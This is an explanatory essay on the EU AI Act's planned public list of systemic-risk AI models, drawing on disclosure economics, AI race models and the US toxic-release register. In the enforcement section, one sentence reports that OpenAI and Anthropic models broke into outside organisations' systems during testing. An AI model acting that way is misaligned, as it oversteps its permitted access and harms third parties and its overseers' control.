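# Publicly Listing Dangerous AI Models: Effects on Developer Behaviour

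## What the EU's list is and what it could change

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages over several years. Article 52(6) requires the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to publish a list of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and keep it up to date. These are models that the law treats as capable of causing large-scale harm.

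Governments have kept public registers of risky companies and products in other industries for decades. These registers are a type of disclosure regime, a rule or practice that makes facts about a company's risks public. The hope is that customers, investors, employees and journalists will respond to those facts, and that the company will change its conduct because it expects them to. It is hard to predict how an AI company's conduct would change. A company whose model is on an official list of dangerous systems might spend more on safety. It might also advertise the entry, since only the most powerful models qualify, or start hiding the facts that put it there.

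### General-purpose models and training compute

The large language models behind chatbots are familiar examples of general-purpose AI models. The legal definition, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52*, covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its maker brings it to market. EU law calls a model's developer the "provider", meaning the company that puts the model on the market under its own name.

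The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model becomes an AI system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The list will therefore name models rather than the chatbots and coding tools that companies build on them, and a developer with four large models could have four entries.

The law identifies the most powerful models mainly by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train them. Training a language model means running text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts the text better. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and the research institute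 Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which by this rule corresponds to between 15 and 16 trillion tokens.

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes systemic risk. That threshold was close to the frontier in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, fifty times the threshold. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace it grows tenfold roughly every seventeen months, but the threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

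### What the law means by systemic risk

The Act ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced models, in the wording quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), so the standard rises as the best models improve. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model.

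The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives these examples of such harm: lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. A model can qualify based on what it could plausibly do, even if no such harm has occurred.

### How a model gets onto the list

Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a model needs to meet only one of two conditions. Either it has high-impact capabilities, which experts judge with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Above the 10^25 threshold, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, without requiring a test first. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's copy of these provisions, sets out the Commission's power to amend the threshold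 as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission is reviewing the number.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the legal text as of 27 July 2026, a developer whose training run will pass 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks after the model meets this condition or it becomes known that it will. The two-week period can therefore start well before release, and even before training ends. The notification must include information showing that the model meets the condition.

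When notifying the Commission of a model, the developer may argue that it "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but has the burden of proving this. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently supported, it must reject them, and the model counts as a systemic-risk model. If the developer does not notify the Commission but the Commission learns of the model another way, it may put the model in the class itself. An official decision that places a named model in a regulated class is called a designation.

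The Commission can also designate a model that is well below the compute threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act. It may do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission, the model's autonomy and use of tools can be among the deciding factors. The developer of a model designated this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The reassessment clause covers only models designated under the annex criteria. Under the Act, the developer of a model that entered through the compute presumption has one chance to object, at notification.

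The duty to publish the list comes last and applies "without prejudice" to intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, so developers have grounds to ask the Commission to leave something out. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act.

### What an entry records, and what follows from it

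An entry on the list would show that a model is very capable or has very wide reach, but not how carefully its developer tests it, guards it against theft or monitors its use. A careful developer and a careless one with equally capable models would therefore receive identical entries.

A factory that has to publish its emissions can improve its figure by emitting less, but a developer cannot get a model off the list by improving its safety work. The objection that Article 52 allows concerns the model's own characteristics, and a better safety team does not make a model less capable. On the wording of the Act, the ways off the list are to build a weaker model, successfully dispute what the model can do, or persuade the Commission that circumstances have changed. If a listing leads to more safety work, it will do so indirectly, through outsiders who see the entry and ask what the developer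 is doing about the risk.

Classification gives developers legal duties that bear on safety. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, attack them deliberately to find weaknesses (adversarial testing), report serious incidents and protect them against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The duties and fines apply whether or not the Commission publishes the model's name, so Article 52(6) adds only publicity. Measuring the list's effect therefore requires separating it from the effect of these duties, which began to apply a year before the Commission could enforce them.

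For models that reached the market before 2 August 2025, the EU's rules apply only from 2 August 2027, so a list published in the meantime might leave out many well-known models.

### The missing list

No published list of systemic-risk models had been found by early December 2026. The Commission's online text of Article 52 links to guidelines on who must comply, but not to a list. Its overview of the obligations for general-purpose models gives the thresholds and an email address for notifications but names no models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) publicises a list of more than 180 organisations that have signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but does not mention a list of systemic-risk models. A list may exist somewhere less visible, but if it is this hard to find, few people would read it and react.

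The Commission must have a fair idea of which models belong on the list. Developers have had to notify it of their most advanced models since August 2025, and its AI Office, which supervises them, has since received information and held technical talks with them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve if talks are not enough. Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and allow the AI Office to demand information, request access to a model to test it, require a developer to reduce risks, impose fines, and order that a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

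The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to developers of general-purpose models, and those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies. The AI Office has published no names, but it must already sort companies in practice to send them different questions.

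The Commission did not name the recipients of its questions. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed only that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models, in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. The Commission later said it had questioned more than 30 companies, again without naming them, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Euractiv attributes the figure of 30 to the questions about copyright, so the group that had to answer on safety may be much smaller. Even a leaked list of recipients would be a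 poor substitute for the missing register, because Virkkunen said that some developers got no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

At a press briefing on 11 September the Commission again gave little away, declining to comment on which model versions were available in the EU, writes Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, citing the German technology site heise. Incidents have made the Commission more open than the law has. In July OpenAI and Anthropic each acknowledged that models had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. By October the EU was investigating both companies over this, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November a Commission spokesperson described the further questions it had put to the two companies, according to Uuk (2026) in *The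 EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both companies now have a public reputation for risk in Brussels that did not come from the Article 52(6) list.

### Unofficial counts

Epoch AI has published the most thorough attempt to work out which models the compute threshold covers. It lists 33 models that it estimates at 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it believes fall below but cannot confidently rule out. The 33 come from American companies, Mistral in France, Chinese developers such as ByteDance, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The table stops at models from mid-2025, so the true number at the end of 2026 must be well above 33. Nearly all the models in the table predate August 2025, which gives their developers until 2027 to comply.

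Epoch's notes show how little developers disclose about training compute. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Only one figure, for Inflection-2, came directly from the developer's announcement. Where a company publishes the model's size and the amount of training data, or the hardware and the length of the training run, Epoch can calculate compute from those figures. Otherwise, it infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score using models with known compute, then reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. It uses the median across benchmarks as its estimate.

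Epoch tested the method by hiding the known compute of several models, one at a time, and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is reasonable for tracking trends but poor for applying a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, above it. An unofficial list of this kind can give the public a rough idea of who is in the class, but it cannot settle borderline cases, and no developer has to respond to it.

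The class is also growing fast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research organisation GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

With 103 models in the class, an entry would carry less stigma and less prestige than it would today, and with 306 it would carry less still. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the class would shrink for a while, but Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will exceed that level by the start of 2027.

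### Three ways a developer could respond

A developer invests in safety when it spends money, assigns staff, runs tests or accepts delays to lower the chance of harm. Signs that require more of the developer are more persuasive, such as a larger safety team, a longer gap between the end of training and release, deeper access for outside evaluators, or a launch postponed after a bad test result. A new policy document is weaker evidence because it is easy to write. To count as an effect of the list, the extra effort must also go beyond what the Act already requires of every systemic-risk model.

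Reputational racing means competing for the status of being known to have the most powerful or most dangerous model. Status depends on other people knowing about it, so much of this conduct would be public. A company might mention its listing in sales material, investor presentations or job advertisements. It might publish compute figures that it used to keep private, or notify a borderline model without arguing that it should be left off the list. Inflection AI announced the 10^25 figure for Inflection-2 in its launch post, so developers sometimes boast about compute. Racing does the most damage when a company cuts its testing short to reach that status before a rival.

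Strategic opacity means withholding information, making it vague or timing its release to avoid a listing or its consequences. One form is threshold avoidance, where a developer stays, or reports that it is, just below the level that triggers a duty. Article 52 leaves room for a developer to notify late, count its compute in its own favour, contest the classification or claim trade secrecy. Most of the evidence would be in the Commission's files, but outsiders could look for companies that stop publishing the size of their models, models sold everywhere except the EU, and a cluster of training runs just under 10^25 FLOP with few just above.

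Epoch's estimates are too coarse to reveal such a cluster, since they can be off by a factor of two and so cannot distinguish 0.9 × 10^25 from 1.1 × 10^25. The Commission's information may not be much better. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute.

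The same act can fit more than one of these descriptions. A developer that holds a model back from Europe may be testing it further or dodging the rules, and one that contests its classification may be right. Some developers may not react at all, since a list would tell OpenAI, Anthropic and their customers little they don't already know. An entry could matter more to a company that few people associate with frontier AI, such as Aramco.

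The Commission's delay in publishing the list is useful to researchers. The duties began in August 2025 and enforcement a year later. If the list appears after that and developers start to change their conduct when it is published, the change would be hard to attribute to the duties alone, especially if developers with models just under the threshold did not change theirs. Investigations under way at the same time would make the comparison less clear.

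## What economic theory predicts

Until the Commission publishes its list, predictions about its effects must rest on incentives and on what happened under older disclosure regimes. Economists have modelled these incentives since the early 1980s, for apple sellers, company managers, rival governments and, more recently, AI developers. None of these models covers an official list of AI models, so how well each one applies to Article 52(6) depends on its assumptions.

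### Why companies disclose unprompted

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that, under certain conditions, a seller who is free to stay silent about a product's quality will reveal it anyway. Under those conditions, a law that requires companies to disclose quality adds little to a law that forbids them to lie about it.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a monopolist who sells closed boxes that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie but can be vague. Suppose the seller promises at least six apples. A buyer can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer can conclude that a box with no label is empty. Since vagueness never earns the seller anything,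 the seller might as well state the true number.

Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's Stanford University slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that the rest average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by disclosing. Once they do, the average of the remaining students falls to 2.45, so those above 2.45 disclose too. This continues until only the weakest student has no reason to disclose.

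*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that any withheld fact is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. In a second version, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the others are no better. Most readers of an AI launch announcement are probably more like this second buyer, since few will check which benchmarks are missing.

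If unravelling worked for frontier AI, developers would publish their training compute, and an official list would only repeat it. Careful developers would also publish their safety tests, so silence would suggest carelessness. But only one of Epoch AI's 33 compute estimates came directly from a developer's announcement, so at least one condition for unravelling must fail.

### Why silence can pay

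One condition is that disclosure costs nothing. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that when disclosure has a cost, such as the expense of an audit or the value of the information to competitors, a company discloses only if its news is better than a certain threshold. At that threshold, the company's value minus the cost of disclosure equals the average value of the companies that stay silent.

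In Smith's example, a disclosure cost of 0.3 grade points puts the threshold at 2.6. A student with a 2.6 who discloses is left with 2.3 after the cost, which is also the average of all the students below 2.6, so anyone with a lower grade stays silent. At a cost of 1.0, nobody discloses. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's findings that a higher cost raises the threshold and that more precise information lowers it, because withholding precise information does the company more harm.

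Publishing a compute figure can help an AI developer's rivals learn how it made its model. The AI Act gives developers another reason not to publish, because a published figure above 10^25 FLOP is evidence that the model belongs in the regulated class. The Act could therefore lead developers to disclose less publicly, even if they all notify the Commission honestly.

Unravelling also requires claims that someone can check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to test. "Our model is safe" is closer to the doctor's claim. Where buyers cannot verify quality, Grossman proposes a warranty against something they can observe, such as a car breaking down. The AI equivalent would be a developer accepting liability for incidents. That could work for frequent, modest failures, but a company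 cannot credibly promise to pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

The remaining condition is that the audience knows whether the company has information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. In the version that Smith presents, some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so those with bad news can hide among them. Suppose that half the students in the grades example have no transcript. Students with grades below about 2.83 then stay silent, and employers treat every silent student as a 2.83, which is generous to most of those hiding a transcript.

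*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* applies the same logic to a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, and buyers cannot tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. Similarly, if a developer publishes nothing about whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer found something alarming, found nothing clear or never looked. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to run evaluations, so the Commission knows that results should exist. A public list of names would let everyone else know this too, which may be its most useful contribution to unravelling.

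In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) show that when companies face lawsuits for withholding bad news, they also disclose less good news. A likely reason is that silence is more reassuring when the law punishes hiding bad news, so a healthy company has less need to prove its health. Marinovic and Varas still find that a stricter legal environment can be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when disclosure would help competitors.

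### The label and the attention that follows it

Listing a model can affect its developer in two ways. Outsiders learn that the model is among the most powerful. Journalists, customers, investors and regulators then watch the developer more closely and react more strongly to its mistakes. Both effects would probably be larger for Aramco than for OpenAI.

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters for safety. A developer spends s units on safety, and the probability of a serious incident is 0.1·e^(−s). That is 10% if the developer spends nothing, 3.7% if it spends one unit and 1.4% if it spends two. An incident costs society 100 units. The developer bears a share a of that cost through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and other people bear the rest.

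Suppose a developer spends s on safety, an incident has probability 0.1e^(−s) and costs 100 in the same units, and the developer bears a share a of that cost. Its total expected cost is then s + 10a·e^(−s), which is lowest when s = ln(10a). If the developer bears half the cost of an incident (a = 0.5), it spends 1.61 and the probability of an incident is 2%. If attention after listing raises its share to 0.8, it spends 2.08 and the probability falls to 1.25%. A developer that bore the whole cost would spend 2.30, and the probability would be 1%.

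Attention makes everyone else safer but leaves this developer worse off. The developer's total expected cost rises from 2.61 to 3.08, while the total cost to society, including the safety spending, falls from 3.61 to 3.33. The developer would therefore pay up to 0.47 to avoid the attention.

The result assumes that the developer knows how its spending affects the risk, that outsiders can trace an incident back to the developer, and that the developer can pay for the damage. A company worth only 30 can bear at most 0.3 of a loss of 100, however closely people watch, so it will spend no more than 1.10 on safety. Attention is therefore least useful against the disasters that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk emphasises, because they could cost more than any company can lose.

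### Stigma against prestige

The label itself also has a value to the developer, which may be positive or negative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that being listed brings prestige worth 1, stigma costing 3 and compliance costs of 2, for a net value of 1 − 3 − 2 = −4. A developer that can stay below the threshold, or hide, at a cost of 3 will do so. If prestige is worth 6 instead, the net value is +1 and the developer seeks the listing. Both outcomes are plausible, since economists have measured threshold avoidance among US factories, and designation has brought banks both gains and losses.

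In the EU, the compliance cost applies whether or not the Commission publishes the name. Without a public list, the developer in the first case would comply, because complying costs 2 and hiding costs 3. Publication adds a net stigma of 2, which raises the cost of complying to 4 and makes hiding worthwhile. A list can therefore push a company to evade its legal duties without adding to them. In the second case, publication turns a burden of 2 into a gain of 1, so a developer with a borderline model has reason to notify the Commission promptly and not argue.

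These calculations leave out the cost of extra attention (0.47), but including it would change neither decision. The cost of hiding matters most. It is higher because the Commission can fine developers and demand information, but the Commission's reliance on developers' own compute figures reduces it.

A developer can avoid the list by training a weaker model that stays below the threshold, which probably reduces the harm it could do. It can also spend 3 on concealing the compute used to train the stronger model, which keeps the developer out of public view but leaves the incident probability at 2%.

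### A list that cannot reward safety

Prestige, stigma and compliance cost are fixed amounts in this example, so they do not change the best level of safety spending. A developer spends 1.61 on safety whether its stigma is 3 or 30, because a safer model with the same capability stays on the list and spending more would not reduce the stigma.

Suppose instead that the list were based on safety, so that the stigma started at 3 and shrank as the developer spent more, at the same rate as the incident probability. The best spending would then be ln(10a + 3), which is 2.08 at a = 0.5. The developer would spend the same amount if attention raised its share of the cost to 0.8. A modest stigma that a company can reduce can therefore raise spending as much as a large increase in scrutiny, while a fixed stigma of any size has no effect on spending. Such a list would require someone to measure safety,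 which is much harder than counting operations.

Einhorn and Ziv (2007), in *Unbalanced Information and the Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities, and Voluntary Disclosure*, describe a similar imbalance in company accounts. Accounts capture some activities better than others, and this influences how managers run the business. Managers have reason to put effort into what outsiders can see. If the only official public fact about a model is that it is powerful, a company that wants recognition has more reason to build another powerful model than to hire another safety tester.

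A fixed cost of listing does not affect how much a developer spends on a given model, but it can affect whether the developer builds the model at all. This may be true of the largest developers too. Outsiders could also compare the safety work of the listed companies. The incentive to improve that work would then come from the comparison, and the list would identify which companies to compare.

### What rivals learn, and when it makes them reckless

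The developer in the example has no competitors. When a developer has competitors, a listing also gives them information, and models of technology races describe how they use it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity", e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

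How much safety teams choose depends on what they know:

- If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk.
- If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

No team's safety level can exceed 1. With full information and e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster. The formulas give these risks for two teams:

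| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No one knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

When teams know only their own capability, the winner is risky only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. When they know everyone's capability, two closely matched teams are enough to produce a risky winner, so public information is more dangerous in the first two rows. In the last row, where enmity is lower and skill matters less, public information is slightly safer.

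Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models two states developing a dangerous military technology. A state with performance k₁ beats a state with performance k₂ with probability e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and over 99% at m = 50.

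Public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is low, but more dangerous when it is high. States that turn out to be far apart compete less, because the laggard sees little point in cutting corners, while states that turn out to be close may sacrifice safety to get ahead. In the model's main illustration, where enmity is 0.9 and µ is 1.44, public and private information are equally risky at m = 6, and above that the danger from close rivals outweighs the restraint of distant ones.

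Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Credible information might have prevented the rush. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 was credible evidence of a close race, so the United States sped up its own satellite programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit the mechanism, so the cases show how it could work but do not test it.

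It is debatable whether decisiveness is high or low in frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high where a technology builds on an existing one, and developers have been scaling up similar models for years. But several companies sell models of similar quality at the same time, so a small lead does not win the whole market. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races become more dangerous when the loser's safety, and not just the winner's, affects everyone. That fits AI, where companies that are behind still release their models.

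An entry on the EU's list would reveal less than either economic model assumes. It would show that an AI model is in the class but not how far it exceeds the threshold, so the list would not distinguish a developer at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from one at 50 × 10^25. An entry could reveal more about an unreleased model, because the Commission may hear of it months before launch. If the Commission published the name immediately, rivals would learn about the model early. Publishing it only at release would remove most of this early information.

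### Warnings that speed rivals up

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) studies a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. A warning helps defenders, for example by prompting them to patch software. But it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, because more advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. The rival weighs the value of catching up against the confirmed danger of rushing. Advanced laboratories have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

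Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and that a rival speeds up only if it thinks the chance of facing an advanced laboratory is at least 50%. A rival's acceleration lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 2 and a less advanced one's by 1. If warning is worth 2 to the laboratory, before subtracting the cost of preparing the report, then under Ding's formula the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. If a subsidy raises that value to 3, laboratories issue 50% more warnings, and the rival speeds up after three quarters of them. In both cases the rival puts the chance that the sender is advanced at 50%, so someone who studied only the published warnings would miss the change in the rival's response.

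Compulsory publication would remove the selection. With the same numbers, the rival would see all the dangerous findings, 60% of them from advanced laboratories, and would speed up every time. A capability list could be worse in one respect, because the warning in Ding's model proves that a specific danger exists, which makes the rival more cautious, while an entry based on compute reveals progress without proving any danger. Ding also finds that adding a confidential reporting channel can sharply reduce how often public warnings cause rivals to speed up. The EU's system currently works as such a channel, since the Commission is notified without publication.

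The result holds only if the rival can still catch up. If the leader is too far ahead, news of its progress discourages the rival. Smith makes a similar distinction for ordinary companies, where the effect of disclosure depends on whether good news for one company is good or bad news for its competitors. Ding does find that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident when the laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent one. The proof assumes the laboratory chose to warn, so it does not apply to a compulsory list.

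Fear of a disaster may not slow rivals down either. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe, because it would hit all of them and coming second would leave them worse off. This result holds only if the winner gains a large advantage. If the effect reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also holds for companies, a list that shows a developer it has fallen behind could make it less careful.

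The prestige of being listed could also attract investors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that more resources per company always bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. If a listing attracted investors, it would therefore speed up development, but its effect on risk would depend on the size of the market.

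Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a first-mover advantage can cause premature release, but that companies may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. In a market where companies benefit from waiting, a list of the developers that have gone first could encourage the others to wait.

### Reputation among users

Newer research uses evolutionary game theory to study whether reputation can discipline developers where regulation is weak. In this approach, players gradually copy whichever strategies have earned the most, rather than calculating the best one. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models two populations, users and developers. In each round, one user meets one developer and decides whether to adopt its product. Safe products cost more to make. Some media outlets investigate developers and pass the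 cost on to their readers, while others save the expense and recommend products at random.

A developer benefits from building safely only if users treat it differently from a careless competitor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the market is worth 10 to a developer and that safety costs 3. If reports lead 20% of users to reject unsafe products, a careless developer loses 2 in sales, which is less than safety would cost. If they lead 40% to do so, it loses 4, so building safely is more profitable.

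The EU's list does not separate careful developers from careless ones, so a user who rejected every model on it would punish both equally and give neither a reason to improve. The list could still lower the cost of investigating by showing journalists which models to look at. That could matter a good deal, because in *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), where commentators can investigate either developers or regulators, this cost is a key factor in whether they do it well. Earlier work by the same group found that safe development required users to base their trust in developers on how effective the regulators were. In that case, a list would help only if people believed that the Commission acts on it.

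Users who use an AI system repeatedly can also learn from their own experience. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users choose among five strategies that differ in when they adopt an AI system and how often they check its output. In this model, stronger punishment for unsafe behaviour makes safe development more attractive in the long run, while weak enforcement allows unsafe developers to survive or even dominate.

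All these economic models assume that users bear the harm and can stop using the product. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it fits the AI Act's systemic risks poorly. The victims of a biological attack may never have used the AI model that made it possible, and the user who planned the attack would have been satisfied with it.

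## What happened when US factories had to report toxic releases

Since the late 1980s, the United States has required factories to report their toxic releases in a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The policy relies on journalists, investors and people living near the factories to put pressure on polluters, even though those neighbours are seldom customers and so cannot take their business elsewhere. The potential victims of a dangerous AI model are in much the same position. The TRI has given economists more than thirty years of data on how companies respond when an unwelcome fact about them becomes public.

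### A form for every chemical

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked 40 metric tons of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, killing an estimated 2,000 people and injuring 100,000. Soon afterwards a pesticide release in West Virginia put 150 people in hospital. These accidents helped to persuade Congress to pass the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, according to EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), a volume of workshop papers. Much of the law concerns emergencies, when fire crews, hospitals and police need to know which chemicals a plant stores and where. The law also created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which Beierle calls a "low-profile provision" in *Environmental Information Disclosure*.

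A manufacturing plant must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and, in a year, makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or uses more than 10,000 pounds of it in some other way. For each such chemical, the plant reports how many pounds it released into the air, water and ground, and how many it sent off site for disposal or recycling. The deadline is 1 July of the following year, according to EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*. The register later added power plants, mines and other industries, and the list of chemicals has grown from about 300 to more than 650. The thresholds apply to the amount a plant handles, not the amount it releases, so a plant can drop out of the register and keep polluting. The totals are in pounds, so a pound of acetone counts as much as a pound of arsenic.

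Nobody else measures most of the releases. According to EPA's *Air Pollutant Report Help*, EPA prescribes no method of calculation, and accuracy varies widely. Many plants don't measure what escapes either. They subtract the amount of a chemical in their products from the amount they bought and report the difference, a practice the National Academies have examined. A small error in either amount can then cause a large error in the reported release. A plant that buys a million pounds of solvent and finds 990,000 pounds in its products would report a release of 10,000 pounds, and a 1% error in the second figure could roughly double that number or reduce it to almost zero.

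EPA makes some checks on the figures that plants report. It phones the plants with the largest releases or the biggest changes since the previous year, according to its *TRI Data Quality*. It also compares the water figures with discharge reports that plants file under other rules. Its occasional site surveys were voluntary and confidential, according to its *TRI Data Quality Reports*, and each covered about 50 of more than 20,000 plants.

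Few citizens read the factories' forms themselves. Bui and Mayer (2003, *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*) think most people who heard about the data probably heard from newspapers, and counted more than 430 news reports in major papers between 1988 and 1995. The Los Angeles Times printed a list of the "Leaders in Toxic Releases" with the names and addresses of the plants. Environmental groups compiled their own lists of the worst polluters in each state. Several corporate environmental managers also told Cohen (2001, *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*) that they watched their competitors' reports closely to see how their own company ranked.

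### A large fall with nothing to compare it to

Reported releases fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1995. EPA called the register a "tremendously successful program", and many states copied it. By 1992 reported releases were 42% below their 1988 level and 80% below their 1987 level. Bui and Mayer give national totals of 16.3 billion pounds for 1987, the first reporting year, and 5.7 billion for 1988. American industry cannot have cut its toxic releases by two thirds in a year, and researchers widely regard the first year's data as unreliable.

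Even the more modest figure does not show that publicity caused the fall. Nobody tracked toxic releases before 1987, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with. The data also cover only plants that had to report, so nobody can tell what similar plants did without the register. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* makes this missing comparison central to its argument. Factories in those years also faced new environmental rules, changing technology and normal fluctuations in their industries. In a survey from the early 1990s cited in the EPA volume, plants gave regulatory compliance and employee health as their two main reasons for reducing releases.

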